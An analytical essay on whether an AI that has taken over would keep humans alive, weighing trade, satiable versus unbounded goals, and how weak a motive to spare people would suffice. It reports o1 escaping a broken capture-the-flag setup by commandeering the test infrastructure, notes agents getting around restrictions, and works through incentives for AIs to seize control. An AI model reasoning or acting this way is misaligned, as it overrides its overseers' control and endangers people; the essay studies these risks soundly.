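People might still survive for a time alongside an indifferent AI. If the AI moved its industry into space early, it might never overheat the Earth, and an unfinished swarm of solar collectors could happen to leave Earth in daylight. People would then be alive because the AI's pursuit of its goals had not yet killed them. They could survive for years or perhaps much longer, but not if the AI ever found a use for the sunlight that reaches Earth.

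### Why trade doesn't guarantee survival

An AI that doesn't care about people might still pay them for something. Those who expect this often appeal to David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything.

Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that eat hot dogs in buns. The table shows how many hours of work each needs.

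| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To make 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To end up with 30 of each by trading | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its lead is greater in buns. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Both therefore save work if they trade two buns for each hot dog. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia saves one hour of work and Sylvania saves five.

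The example assumes that Freedonia must either trade with Sylvania or leave it alone. If Freedonia could also seize Sylvania's land, and the land would save it two hours of work, it would gain more by doing that than by trading. Yudkowsky makes this point about the European conquest of the Americas, where the labor of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024), a LessWrong reply to Yudkowsky, argues that he should have put more weight on Ricardo's assumption that each country can refuse to trade and support itself, and so accepts only deals that leave it better off. Suppose instead that the dictator of England conquered Portugal, the other country in Ricardo's example. He would still do well to divide the work between them by comparative advantage, but that principle doesn't determine who keeps what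 the work produces, so whether the Portuguese got anything for their work would depend on him.

### Wages too low to live on

An AI that never used force might still pay people too little to live on. Yudkowsky compares buying sunlight from a superintelligence to selling Arnault an Oreo for $77. Arnault might value an Oreo at more than $77, but he won't pay that much if he can get one for less elsewhere.

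Suppose a person in a space habitat needs about 12 kilowatts and a machine that can do the same work needs 330 watts, the earlier estimates for keeping a person alive and for running an upload. If machines take few resources to build, the AI won't give much more than 330 watts for the work. That is about one thirty-sixth of what the person needs (own arithmetic), so the person would starve even though both sides could gain from the exchange.

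Horses were once in this position. Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) quotes an account of how tractors reduced the need for draft horses, many of which went to slaughter. One reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* wrote that the number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, then recovered to around 6.65 million. The same reader thought people now keep horses for the pleasure of riding, which suggests that the remaining horses are fed mostly because people like them.

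*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that AIs are unlikely to replace human workers the way engines replaced horses, partly because AIs may not be perfect substitutes for people. People can also use new technology to become more productive, and they own the AIs, so they will spend some of the profits on things other people make. These may be good reasons to expect high wages while humans remain in charge, but after a takeover people would no longer own the AIs and could use only the technology the AIs let them have.

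Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* (2026) relies instead on a shortage of computing power. If AIs have too few chips to do everything, they should save them for the most valuable tasks and leave the rest to people. An AI that had just taken over might therefore pay well for human labor for a time. But it could use that labor to build more chips, and it would have less reason to hire anyone as computers became plentiful. *On comparative advantage and AGI* accepts that maximizing total output would always leave some tasks for people, but denies that this alone would let them flourish.

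Human help could even have negative value to an AI. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* imagined a toddler offering to cook your dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. You would probably refuse even if the toddler worked for free, because you would have to supervise and the ingredients would likely be wasted. An AI might refuse human workers for similar reasons, since they would be slow by its standards and would need air, food and instructions.

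None of this proves that trade would fail. One of Yudkowsky's critics noted that ordinary workers sell their labor to billionaires for far more than $77, and that some countries with almost no army live safely beside powerful neighbors. The critic also complained, correctly, that Yudkowsky had never shown that people would have nothing valuable to sell. Yudkowsky's argument shows only that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on. He does add that it would be odd if people could use Earth's sunlight to make things a superintelligence valued more than what it could make with the same light. The human economy now runs on about 1/9,000 of that power, so an AI that gave up Earth's sunlight in exchange for what people produce would give up about 9,000 times the power people now use to produce it.

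The same critic suggested that people might sell goods valued for who made them, as the Amish sell novelty goods to customers who don't particularly care about the Amish. In a large enough economy, a tiny demand for human-made goods could support many people. But the AI would have to want such goods, and want real humans to make them rather than equally capable machines. Even then, it would need only enough people to supply them.

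## Goals that can be satisfied and goals that always want more

Yudkowsky's argument about the billionaire assumes that an AI can always do a little better with a little more sunlight. That depends on the AI's goal. An AI that tries to prove theorems can always use another star, so its goal is resource-hungry. An AI that tries to keep one statue standing needs the statue, some maintenance and perhaps a guard. Its goal is satiable, because limited resources satisfy it completely or almost completely.

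### What the last billionth is worth

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Suppose an AI has one star and could eventually have 10²¹, and let x be the number it ends up with. Its utility function might be:

- capped: U(x) = x up to a limit K, and K for anything more
- logarithmic: U(x) = ln x, so that every doubling adds the same amount
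- linear: U(x) = x, so that every star adds the same amount

Suppose that sparing humanity means giving up the last billionth of those stars, a trillion stars or about 20 galaxies. That is more than the AI would lose by a month's delay, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The table compares this loss with everything the AI could gain beyond its first star, and with the gain from a second star alone (own calculations, with K set at 1,000 stars).

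| Utility function | Loss as a share of everything the AI could gain | Loss compared with the value of a second star |
|---|---|---|
| Capped | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 billionths as large |
| Linear | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | a trillion times as large |

All three AIs give up the same trillion stars. For the linear AI, this is a trillion times as bad as having one star instead of two. For the logarithmic AI, it is about a billionth as bad as having one star instead of two. The capped AI loses nothing it wants.

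The middle column shows a much smaller difference between the linear and logarithmic AIs. To keep the trillion stars, the linear AI would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of falling back to a single star, and the logarithmic AI would accept a chance of one in 48 billion. So whether diminishing returns make a small fractional loss much easier to accept depends on what the AI would get in exchange.

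A limit on what an AI wants helps people only if the limit is low. An AI that wanted 1,000 stars would probably start with the nearest one, the Sun. An AI could leave Earth's sunlight alone without losing anything only if its goal needed less than the rest of the Sun's output, or if it could wait for other stars.

Some utility functions level off without ever becoming flat. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and Will MacAskill, recommends training AIs to approximate one of these:

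u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly the function levels off. With α at 0.01, an AI with $1,000 already has 99.995% of the maximum utility money could give it. With $100,000, it lacks only about 10⁻⁴³⁴ of that maximum (own arithmetic). More money always helps such an AI, so one that was completely indifferent to people would still take Earth's sunlight if doing so carried no risk and took no effort. But almost any reason not to would stop it.

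### Would at least one AI want everything?

Yudkowsky expects that even if many superintelligences were content with a few gigawatts, at least one would want all the sunlight. One reason he gives in the essay on MIRI's site is that developers discard AIs that do little. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped there, Meta or another company would keep going.

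This argument is convincing for lazy AIs, but an agent can work hard without wanting much for itself. Forethought points out that most people are cautious with money, don't fully share their employers' aims, and still do useful work for pay. Developers therefore have less reason to discard satiable AIs than lazy ones.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses a critic's argument that extreme power doesn't generally serve a goal better than moderate power. The paper responds that this is doubtful, because developers will probably have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals, and extreme power would serve many of those goals better. For example, a company that wants an AI to make money has no obvious reason to set an upper limit.

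The AIs that attempt a takeover are also likely to want more than the average AI. Suppose people offer an AI a guaranteed payment, and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing. An AI with Forethought's utility function gets 99.97% of its maximum utility from $800, so if offered that much, it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. An AI whose utility is linear in resources, if guaranteed a tenth of the universe, would attempt one at any chance above 10% (own arithmetic). So even if most AIs had goals that could be satisfied, the ones that took over might not have such goals.

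Yudkowsky also thinks training is likely to give an AI a mixture of goals, at least one of which can always be furthered with more resources, because a goal that covers the whole world is simpler than one limited in space, time and effort. Thornley and MacAskill are less sure. They consider their own function only slightly more complex than a linear one, and say it is hard to predict which kind of AI would be favored by training.

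Even a goal with little weight can lead an AI to take nearly everything if that goal can never be fully satisfied. Suppose that 99 of an AI's hundred goals need one star each, and that the last has very little weight but is linear, so each extra star adds the same value. Once the AI has 99 stars for the other goals, it has no competing use for the rest of the 10²¹ stars, so it takes them all for the last goal. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives a similar example, in which 90% of an AI's motivation takes few resources to satisfy and 10% is ambitious. If developers satisfy the 90%, the ambitious part drives nearly everything the AI does, although the AI would still be more deterred by the risk of getting caught than a purely ambitious one.

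This works only if none of the other goals conflicts with expansion. If the AI also disliked large changes or wanted to keep people alive, it would have to weigh that goal against the linear part, and then the goal's small weight would matter.

Finally, Yudkowsky warns that a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option it considers good enough, might build an agent that always wants more. For example, a satisficer that wants at least a thousand paperclips could build a machine that makes as many as possible, which might be less work than making a thousand itself.

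Nothing in the goal of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any outcome that is good enough, rules out building a machine that keeps producing more without limit. But a machine that stops at a thousand units would also be good enough, and might be just as easy to build. The satisficer's goal alone doesn't determine which it would choose.

An agent with Forethought's utility function is different because it does look for the best option. It would have a reason not to build a linear successor, which might gamble away resources the agent needs. Thornley and MacAskill also argue that the agent would have no reason to give up its caution. With many kinds of risk aversion, an agent that refuses a bet once would accept a long series of the same bet, and might conclude that it should always take such bets. Their function avoids this. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues,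 2026) calculates that an AI with α at 0.01 values an even chance of $100 at about $38. It values ten independent chances at about $380, so it prefers a sure $39 to one chance and a sure $390 to ten.

Yudkowsky includes the point about lazy agents "with some hesitation" and asks readers to rely on his simpler arguments. The simplest is that not everyone picks up a $20 bill in the street, but someone will try to pick up a billion dollars. This argument works well if many AIs share power. If a single AI has all the power, he has to show that this AI wants everything, which is harder.

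### Persistence in a task

Yudkowsky also argues that training on hard problems rewards persistence, and he has evidence from a real system. In 2024, OpenAI tested its o1 model on a "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model tries to break into a computer and read a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The target computer failed to start because of a fault in the test setup. The model searched the network and found that a second fault let it control the software that ran the test computers. It briefly tried to repair the target, then started a new copy of it with a command that printed the flag, and read the flag from the logs.

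OpenAI had trained o1 by rewarding chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. Yudkowsky says this taught it to notice mistakes, back up and try another approach, and that it used the same habits to get past the broken computer. He compares o1 to Stockfish, a chess program that tries to hold on to every pawn. Someone could build a version that gives up a pawn when a win is certain, but that version wouldn't be any simpler.

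Models have become more persistent since then. By 2026, AI agents could work on a task for many hours, and in both evaluations and real incidents, some got around faults and restrictions to finish it. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction that AIs trained on harder problems will try harder.

But it doesn't show that they want unlimited resources. An agent can pursue a target persistently without wanting more once it gets there. The o1 model's target was a flag, one short piece of text, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it looked for a second one. Stockfish's goal is capped too. A win is the best result it can get, and taking more pawns doesn't improve that result.

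To find out whether an AI wants more, researchers would have to see what it does when it can take more than its task requires. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a question in which an AI learns that the rules allow it to ask for extra computing power and wider permissions, and it can request either the maximum or only what its current tasks need. This tests the right thing, but a model with real access might not act the way it answers a multiple-choice question.

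Modest behavior is also weak evidence that an AI's goals can be satisfied. Yudkowsky imagines a clever friend who seems content with a small life, and points out that nobody has ever offered him the universe. Similarly, an AI that asks for little in a test hasn't been offered vastly more.

### AIs with modest or messy wants

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt suggests that AIs might not want a fast industrial expansion, either because they don't care about it or because they dislike change. In the discussion below the notes, he says it is plausible that a superintelligent AI's preferences would not be entirely linear.

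He doesn't think this makes much difference to how many people would die. If several AIs had power and some wanted to expand quickly, those AIs would do so unless the others fought them or they all reached an agreement. Even AIs with no interest in expanding might kill people as a side effect of something else.

According to a Redwood Research post, it is quite plausible that AIs' unintended wants will take few resources to satisfy. For instance, an AI might want a grader to give its work a high score, and developers could simply give it one. The post's author tested what Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, would accept as payment. In one of two trials, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, plus $5 for completing the task. In the other, it refused to choose, and it generally denied having preferences of its own. If an AI won't say what it wants, developers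 can't easily tell whether it would take much to satisfy.

Thornley and MacAskill would rather train AIs to be easy to satisfy. They imagine an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and suppose that a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. A linear AI would cooperate only if people offered it more than half the universe. An AI with their utility function, and α at 0.01, would want far less. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it x dollars, it cooperates when

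0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

The smallest payment that works is about $394, or a wage of around ten cents a day. Even if α were 10,000 times smaller, about $3.94 million would be enough. They don't expect training to produce exactly this function. They say an AI's preferences could be messy and vary with context, as long as it generally preferred a wage it was likely to get to a takeover that was less likely to succeed.

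Researchers have begun to test whether such training works. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then tested it with astronomically high stakes. Before training, it chose the safe, cooperative option 2.45% of the time. Afterward it did so 46% to 67% of the time, depending on the method. The training therefore carried over to far larger stakes, but even the best method failed about a third of the time.

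Dhoot and colleagues tried a different approach. They wrote a description of a cautious character, including the line "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four models to act as though they always had it in front of them. In one test question, the model has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between two gambles:

- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000

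The target utility function favors the smaller prize, even though the larger one has an average gain nearly 48 times as high (own arithmetic).

Google's Gemma models took on the character much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen models. When the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best-trained Qwen models still made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for those trained directly on the original questions. With Gemma, the simpler methods of training directly on the questions did as well or better.

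In all of these tests, models choose between hypothetical prizes. A model could learn to choose cautiously without having a goal that a small amount of resources would satisfy, just as a person can invest cautiously on behalf of someone who wants to be as rich as possible.

### A limited goal pursued with certainty

A capped goal gives an AI no reason to get more of the thing it wants, but it may still have reasons to protect what it has. *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* proposes a very small goal, to keep a tungsten cube on the desk of someone called Dario, presumably Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The AI's utility is

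∫₀^∞ exp(−0.231t) × [1 if the cube is on the desk at time t, 0 if not] dt

where t is in years. The exponential makes later years count for less, so half of the total comes from the first three years. After about 90 years, less than a billionth remains (own arithmetic). The AI therefore has almost no direct use for distant galaxies.

But somebody might move the cube. Suppose there is a 1% chance that people will take it away at the start, and that the AI could reduce this to 0.1% by seizing control, without adding any other risk. It would then gain 0.9% of everything it values. The formula doesn't penalize harming people, so the AI would seize control. Caring mostly about the next few years doesn't remove this incentive, because people are most likely to interfere then.

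*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same problem more generally. A capable system might conclude that the surest way to achieve its objectives is to control anything that could interfere with them, including the people who might switch it off or change its goals. Similarly, the chess engine Stockfish can't do better than win a game, but it will still take another pawn if that makes the win more certain.

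An AI that wanted its cube to be as safe as possible might also find a use for the stars. Let q(x) be the chance that the goal fails when the AI has x stars. If R is all the stars it could have and c is the number it would give up to spare people, those stars are worth

q(R − c) − q(R)

as a share of its maximum utility. Suppose the chance of failure is one in a million with one star and halves each time the AI doubles its resources. The last billionth of 10²¹ stars would then reduce the chance of failure by 10⁻³⁶ (own arithmetic). That is 10²⁷ times less than the same stars are worth to a linear AI, but an indifferent AI would still take them if nothing counted against it.

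But at some point, gathering more resources would probably make the cube less safe. Every new swarm needs machines that could malfunction, and copies of the AI in other galaxies might develop different goals. Even a tiny risk would outweigh a gain of 10⁻³⁶. An AI with a goal this small might well stop long before reaching the last galaxy, but it could still decide to take full control of Earth, where the cube and nearly all the threats to it are.

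Thornley and MacAskill consider whether caution itself could lead an AI to attempt a takeover. In their example, an AI likes blue paperclips, hates red ones, and faces a 20% chance of a disaster that creates 2,000 red ones. A successful takeover would prevent the disaster, but an attempt has a 50% chance of success, which leaves a 10% chance of disaster. If the AI cooperates, it has a 51% chance of being paid, and it can spend the money on blue paperclips to make up for some of the red ones. That leaves a 9.8% chance of disaster without payment. A payment worth 394 paperclips makes a disaster only about a fiftieth as bad for this AI, so it cooperates. The margin is only about 0.02%, though a larger payment would widen it (own arithmetic).

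The example depends on the takeover being risky, and it no longer applies once an AI has taken over, because the AI then doesn't need anyone to pay it. Thornley and MacAskill accept that AIs confident enough of success would rebel. Redwood Research also warns that giving an AI what it wants when that takes few resources won't keep it under control once it is vastly more powerful than humanity.

Developers could also try to limit how certain the AI needs to be, by telling it to stop once it is 99.9% sure of success. It would then have no reason to keep making the cube safer. But this would make it a satisficer, which accepts any plan that meets its threshold, so it could still choose to kill everyone if that also made it 99.9% sure the cube was safe.

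## How weak a motive would be enough

An AI that gives people no weight will take their sunlight however little it gains. Christiano doubts that anyone can be confident an AI would be so indifferent. He thinks even an extremely weak reason to keep people alive could be enough for it to spare them.

### Christiano's threshold

Christiano made the argument in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* In steps, it goes roughly like this:

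1. By killing everyone, an AI would gain somewhere between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources.
2. If it would give up more than that to have people survive, it spares them. If it would give up more than that to be rid of them, it kills them even if it has no use for their resources.
3. People and human societies give up more than a trillionth of what they have for many things they barely care about.
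4. An AI's preferences will probably be messy too, so nobody can be confident that it has no preference of this size about the civilization that built it.

The range in step 1 covers most of the disagreement about delay. At Ord's rate of loss, a two-day delay would lose a trillionth of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of five and a half years would lose a billionth (own arithmetic).

Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100 a year, or one cent per person every 800,000 years. A billionth would be $100,000 a year, perhaps enough to employ one person. He says people would spend more than a trillionth on, for example, protecting the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods that almost nobody believes in.

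But humanity's money belongs to eight billion separate people, and it takes only one of them to give a cause $100. Humanity's total spending is therefore poor evidence of how a single mind acts on its weakest preferences. An individual is a better comparison, and individuals readily spend tiny fractions of their time on weak preferences. Someone who takes one second to step around a snail has spent about 30 billionths of a year on it. People can hardly act on a motive that warrants only a billionth of their year, because almost anything they do takes longer than that.

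Shulman agreed with Christiano "approximately in full". Soares repeated that his post was only about indifferent AIs. He called some explanations of how an AI might come to care slightly, such as by chance, "galaxy-brained" (too clever to be convincing), but didn't claim to be certain they were wrong.

Shulman wasn't satisfied, because the post also tried to answer people who argue that an AI might spare humanity because doing so would take few of its resources. An AI with no affection for people could still have a reason to spare them. It might want them for trade or scientific study, or be unsure how other powerful beings would react to their deaths. People usually suggest that a weak motive could come from training on human data, trade with other civilizations, or the AI's suspicion that someone is testing it in a simulation.

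### Peaches and apples

The reader who asked Greenblatt to imagine giving up a whole galaxy to preserve Earth also made the main objection to this argument. In the discussion below *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, this commenter imagined valuing peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05. Someone with those tastes would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1% for apples. Even a shopper who liked some variety might buy only their five favorite fruits, leaving out apples if those ranked tenth. Similarly, an AI could slightly value human survival and never spend anything on it.

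Whether it spends anything depends on how its preferences combine. Suppose an AI has resources R and gives people a share s. If its utility is logarithmic in both uses, with a weight ε on people, then

U = (1 − ε) ln((1 − s)R) + ε ln(sR)

and the best choice is s = ε. An AI that gives people a weight of one billionth spends one billionth of its resources on them, whether it has one star or 10²¹. A linear AI has

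U = a(1 − s)R + bsR

where b is the value it gets from a unit of resources spent on people and a is the value it gets from the same unit spent on something else. If a is even slightly larger than b, the best choice is s = 0. It would make no difference if apples were worth $4.99.

The logarithmic formula assumes a kinder AI than is apparent. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an AI that uses this formula and gives people any positive weight would do anything to avoid leaving them with nothing. It is more realistic to treat human survival as a yes-or-no choice, in which the AI either gives up the resources needed to keep people alive or doesn't. The AI then spares people if it values their survival more than what its other goals would lose.

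If an AI's utility from its other goals is logarithmic in resources, losing a small fraction of its resources lowers its utility by an amount about equal to that fraction, however rich it is. If its utility is linear, the loss equals the number of stars it gives up. The table shows how strong a motive each AI would need to accept a month's delay (own arithmetic), using Ord's range for the number of reachable stars.

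| Reachable stars | Stars lost in a month | Value of human survival needed, logarithmic AI | Value of each person needed, linear AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 15 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.9 stars |
| 10²² | 150 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 19 stars |
| 10²³ | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 190 stars |

The logarithmic AI will give up a certain fraction of its resources for people, however much it has. The linear AI will give up only a fixed amount, so the richer the universe turns out to be, the more likely it is to kill everyone.

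A fixed penalty for killing people can be too small to protect them, even when it looks large. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on Redwood Research's site suggested an AI that loses one unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. Killing everyone would lose it eight billion units, far more than it would gain from the solar system but far less than it would gain from the reachable universe. The reader expected such an AI to slow its expansion so that people could live. However, it would kill everyone to avoid an hour's delay, because eight billion units are worth only eight million stars, and with 10²¹ stars in reach, it would lose that many by waiting 23 minutes.

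Another commenter made the fixed-price objection in terms of computing. They expected most AIs from Earth to prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, because people are so prominent in the data that AIs learn from. But they argued that the AI would actually be choosing between people and slightly more computing. Allowing eight tonnes of matter per person, they estimated that an AI could turn that matter into computers that do at least about 10³⁹ operations per second. All existing computers together would need about three billion years to do that many. The commenter concluded that this rules out any future for people with physical bodies.

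That is a huge amount of computing, but eight tonnes for each of eight billion people is only 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the Sun's mass. An AI that judged the loss as a share of its resources would hardly notice it. An AI that valued human life at a fixed amount of computing would weigh three billion years of computing against the value it placed on one more second of a person's life.

### Greenblatt's answer

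Greenblatt replied that by slight caring, he means that the AI would actually give up between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, even after learning that it was extremely rich. He wasn't assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. The shopper in the example has only what Greenblatt calls a "slight preference" for apples, and he agrees that the size of the universe could swamp a preference like that. He also agrees that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favor the people who happened to be using some of it first.

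So Greenblatt and the commenter disagree about how often an AI's care for people would take the form of a share, not about what a linear AI with a slight preference would do. Greenblatt considers this form natural. The commenter thought it described people and "parliaments of subagents" fairly well, but not a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for successful behavior.

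Suppose an AI's mind were a parliament of subagents, made up of a billion equally strong motives that bargain with one another, and one of them was to keep people alive. If the AI divided its resources equally among the motives, people would get a billionth. If it decided each use of resources by a vote among them, the motive to keep people alive would lose whenever it conflicted with the rest. The same motives could therefore lead the AI to save everyone or no one, depending on how it settled conflicts between them.

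Those conflicts also might not last. Another commenter estimated a 50% chance that AIs able to reason about their own goals would end up maximizing their strongest motive, partly because a mind with one goal may be more stable than one that divides power among several.

A third critic thought it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share people's insensitivity to scale. People will often pay about the same for a small benefit as for one many times larger, and the critic argued that an AI with this habit would be much less capable. That seems right if the habit affected all of the AI's decisions. But an AI could set aside a billionth of its resources for people, spend the rest carefully, and remain almost exactly as capable as before.

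### Refusing to kill for gain

Greenblatt's evidence that care can take this form is that people often care about more than the final arrangement of matter. He thinks even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, or kill aliens for their possessions when leaving the aliens alone would take so small a share of humanity's resources.

He is probably right about most people, though nobody has ever faced this choice, and some people have killed for far less. But the example shows a strong motive. Someone who refuses a hundred billion stars in exchange for eight billion lives values each life at more than 12 stars or, more likely, refuses to trade lives for stars at all. An AI with a rule like that against killing would spare people even if doing so took a large part of its resources, so it would hardly matter how small the fraction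 was. Christiano's argument is about AIs with far weaker motives.

Greenblatt's example shows that a motive need not fade as an agent gets richer. Someone who won't kill a neighbor for money usually still won't after learning that the neighbor's house is worth more than it looked. An AI could have a weak version of this attitude and avoid killing people as long as sparing them took no more than a billionth of its resources. But we can't judge whether training produces anything like this attitude in AIs from how firmly people refuse to murder.

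One commenter doubted that people respect other beings as much as Greenblatt supposes. The commenter imagined a planet of conscious creatures whose society wants to build a machine that will turn everyone, including the children, into paperclips, and predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention. They might well, but mainly to protect the children rather than to take the aliens' resources. The example gives no reason to think that people would kill the aliens for a slightly larger share of the universe.

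### Other causes with an equal claim

Even an AI that would set aside a share of its resources for people has to divide those resources among everything it cares about. One commenter suggested that it might care about a "nigh-infinite" number of other things at least as much as it cares about people. Each would get a tiny share, and the share for people might be less than the AI would lose by slowing down for them.

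If an AI divided its resources equally among N causes and people were one of them, they would get 1/N. A month's delay loses 15 trillionths of the AI's resources, so the share for people would be larger than that loss unless there were more than about 67 billion causes (own arithmetic). If the AI spent nearly everything on one main goal and divided a thousandth equally among the small causes, the limit would be about 67 million small causes.

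Most estimates put the number of animal species below sixty-seven million, but a list that included possible things as well as existing ones could easily be longer. If an AI cared equally about every kind of mind it could create, its list would easily reach trillions. People would then survive only if the AI favored beings that already existed, or people in particular. But equal weights are only a simple assumption, and an AI trained on human writing might care more about people than about most items on such a list.

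Another reader raised the case of an AI that cares about people no more than about whales or chimpanzees. Greenblatt thought AIs would naturally care more about people's preferences, but conceded the point. He estimated that keeping the Earth undamaged for the animals might delay the AI by as long as three years, so the loss would be 36 times as large as from a one-month delay. The AI would also have a stronger reason to accept the delay, since it would be saving every animal it cared about as well as the people.

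Some of the other causes might also conflict with leaving the Earth alone. The peaches commenter pointed out that an AI that acts on tiny motives might act on ones to remake the Earth. It might want to make the planet more beautiful, fill it with intelligent life, or cure cancer in some way that killed all the patients. An AI trained as an assistant might want to create lots of rewarding work for an assistant. The commenter saw no reason to expect an AI to act on the motive we like and ignore the others.

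Greenblatt replied that an AI could destroy the Earth for such a purpose and still keep people alive elsewhere using few resources. This reply covers an AI that wants a more beautiful planet, but not one that wants to change or kill people. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that motives of that kind add an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. He considers them unlikely because an AI that had thought about its values would probably care about something less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

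### Small priorities that nobody acts on

Greenblatt compares AIs to human organizations, which rarely do a good job on minor priorities unrelated to their main work. The comparison is easy to believe. An organization with a million employees that gave a priority one billionth of its working time would spend less than two hours a year on it (own arithmetic), less than it would take to decide who should do the work. Greenblatt thinks an AI directing a massive industrial expansion might do better than people. The overhead would indeed be relatively small for an AI with a large swarm of solar collectors, since a billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight that reaches Earth.

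But the AI has to act long before it has a large swarm. A billionth of the power people use today is 20 kilowatts, which would keep fewer than two people alive by the earlier estimate of 12 kilowatts each. When industry reached the 3 K heat limit, after about eight doublings from today's level, a billionth of its power would support around 430 people. It would not support everyone until industry had doubled about 32 times (own arithmetic).

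An AI that gave people a billionth of whatever it had at the time would let nearly everyone die. To save them, it would have to base their share on everything it ever expected to own, and use that share in advance. At the heat limit, building shelters for everyone might occupy its entire industry for several days. The AI would have to put this work ahead of all its other projects during the busiest period of its history, even though it gave people a weight of only one billionth.

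A careful planner would have no trouble with this. A firm that knew it would soon own the galaxy could borrow against it to pay for shelters. The project would also be too big to forget. But an AI that based its budgets on present income, like a human organization, might never approve the project.

An AI may also fail to act on a weak preference because the task has many steps. The peaches commenter imagined a language model that replaces galaxies with things it likes, choosing at random but favoring what it likes more. Suppose it picks a preserved Earth 1% of the time. If each choice took one step, it would put preserved Earths in about 200 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. If it had to make the same choice at each of ten steps, it would complete the plan once in 10²⁰ attempts, and there would almost certainly be no preserved Earths (own arithmetic). An AI's quick answer about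 whether it would like people to survive may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do over a long project. This reasoning depends on the AI reconsidering at every step, which a capable planner might not do.

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt on LessWrong, John Clark Levin doubts that a misaligned AI would weigh small motives so rationally. He writes that when current AIs defy people, they are usually hallucinating, behaving as though psychotic, or playing a malicious character. He expects some future cases to be similar. An AI might, for example, run a physics experiment whose results so upset its picture of the world that it set out to kill everyone, even if it lost a great deal by doing so. It might not then compare the value of human lives with the number of galaxies it would lose by waiting.

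Greenblatt thinks the more obvious kinds of irrationality are unlikely because developers select AIs for capability. That is reasonable for most decisions, since an AI that constantly lost track of its goals would have trouble taking over the world. It is less reassuring about a goal that the AI never had to pursue in training and that barely affects its success.

### How likely is a weak motive to be enough?

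In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt gives perhaps an 85% chance that a misaligned AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gives about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because of impatience, competition between AIs, or neglect. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a 68% chance that the AI would have such a motive and that it would be enough, which he rounds to 70%.

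He then adjusts for the possibility, perhaps 30% likely, that the AI would have a large motive, meaning that it would give up more than a thousandth of its resources for people. A motive that strong would probably overcome the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, which brings the chance that people have enough protection to 72%. He also allows for the possibility that some AIs might not want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, he estimates about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

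In a later comment, he was less optimistic. He put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of all people, or does something similarly bad to them, at maybe 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at maybe 25%. He also gave a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough about keeping people alive to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it, enough to cover nearly seven months of delay. He gave a 75% chance that trade with others would give AIs a reason to spend that much, if they cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

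If those two chances were independent, and the AIs did care about trade and had no better offer, the chance of at least one sufficient motive would be 84%, almost the same as his original 85% (own arithmetic). But Greenblatt agrees that the two chances are related. He would lower both if people turned out, on reflection, not to care about rescuing other people. If the conditions on trade had only an even chance of holding, the 84% would fall to 59%, and without trade it would be 35%.

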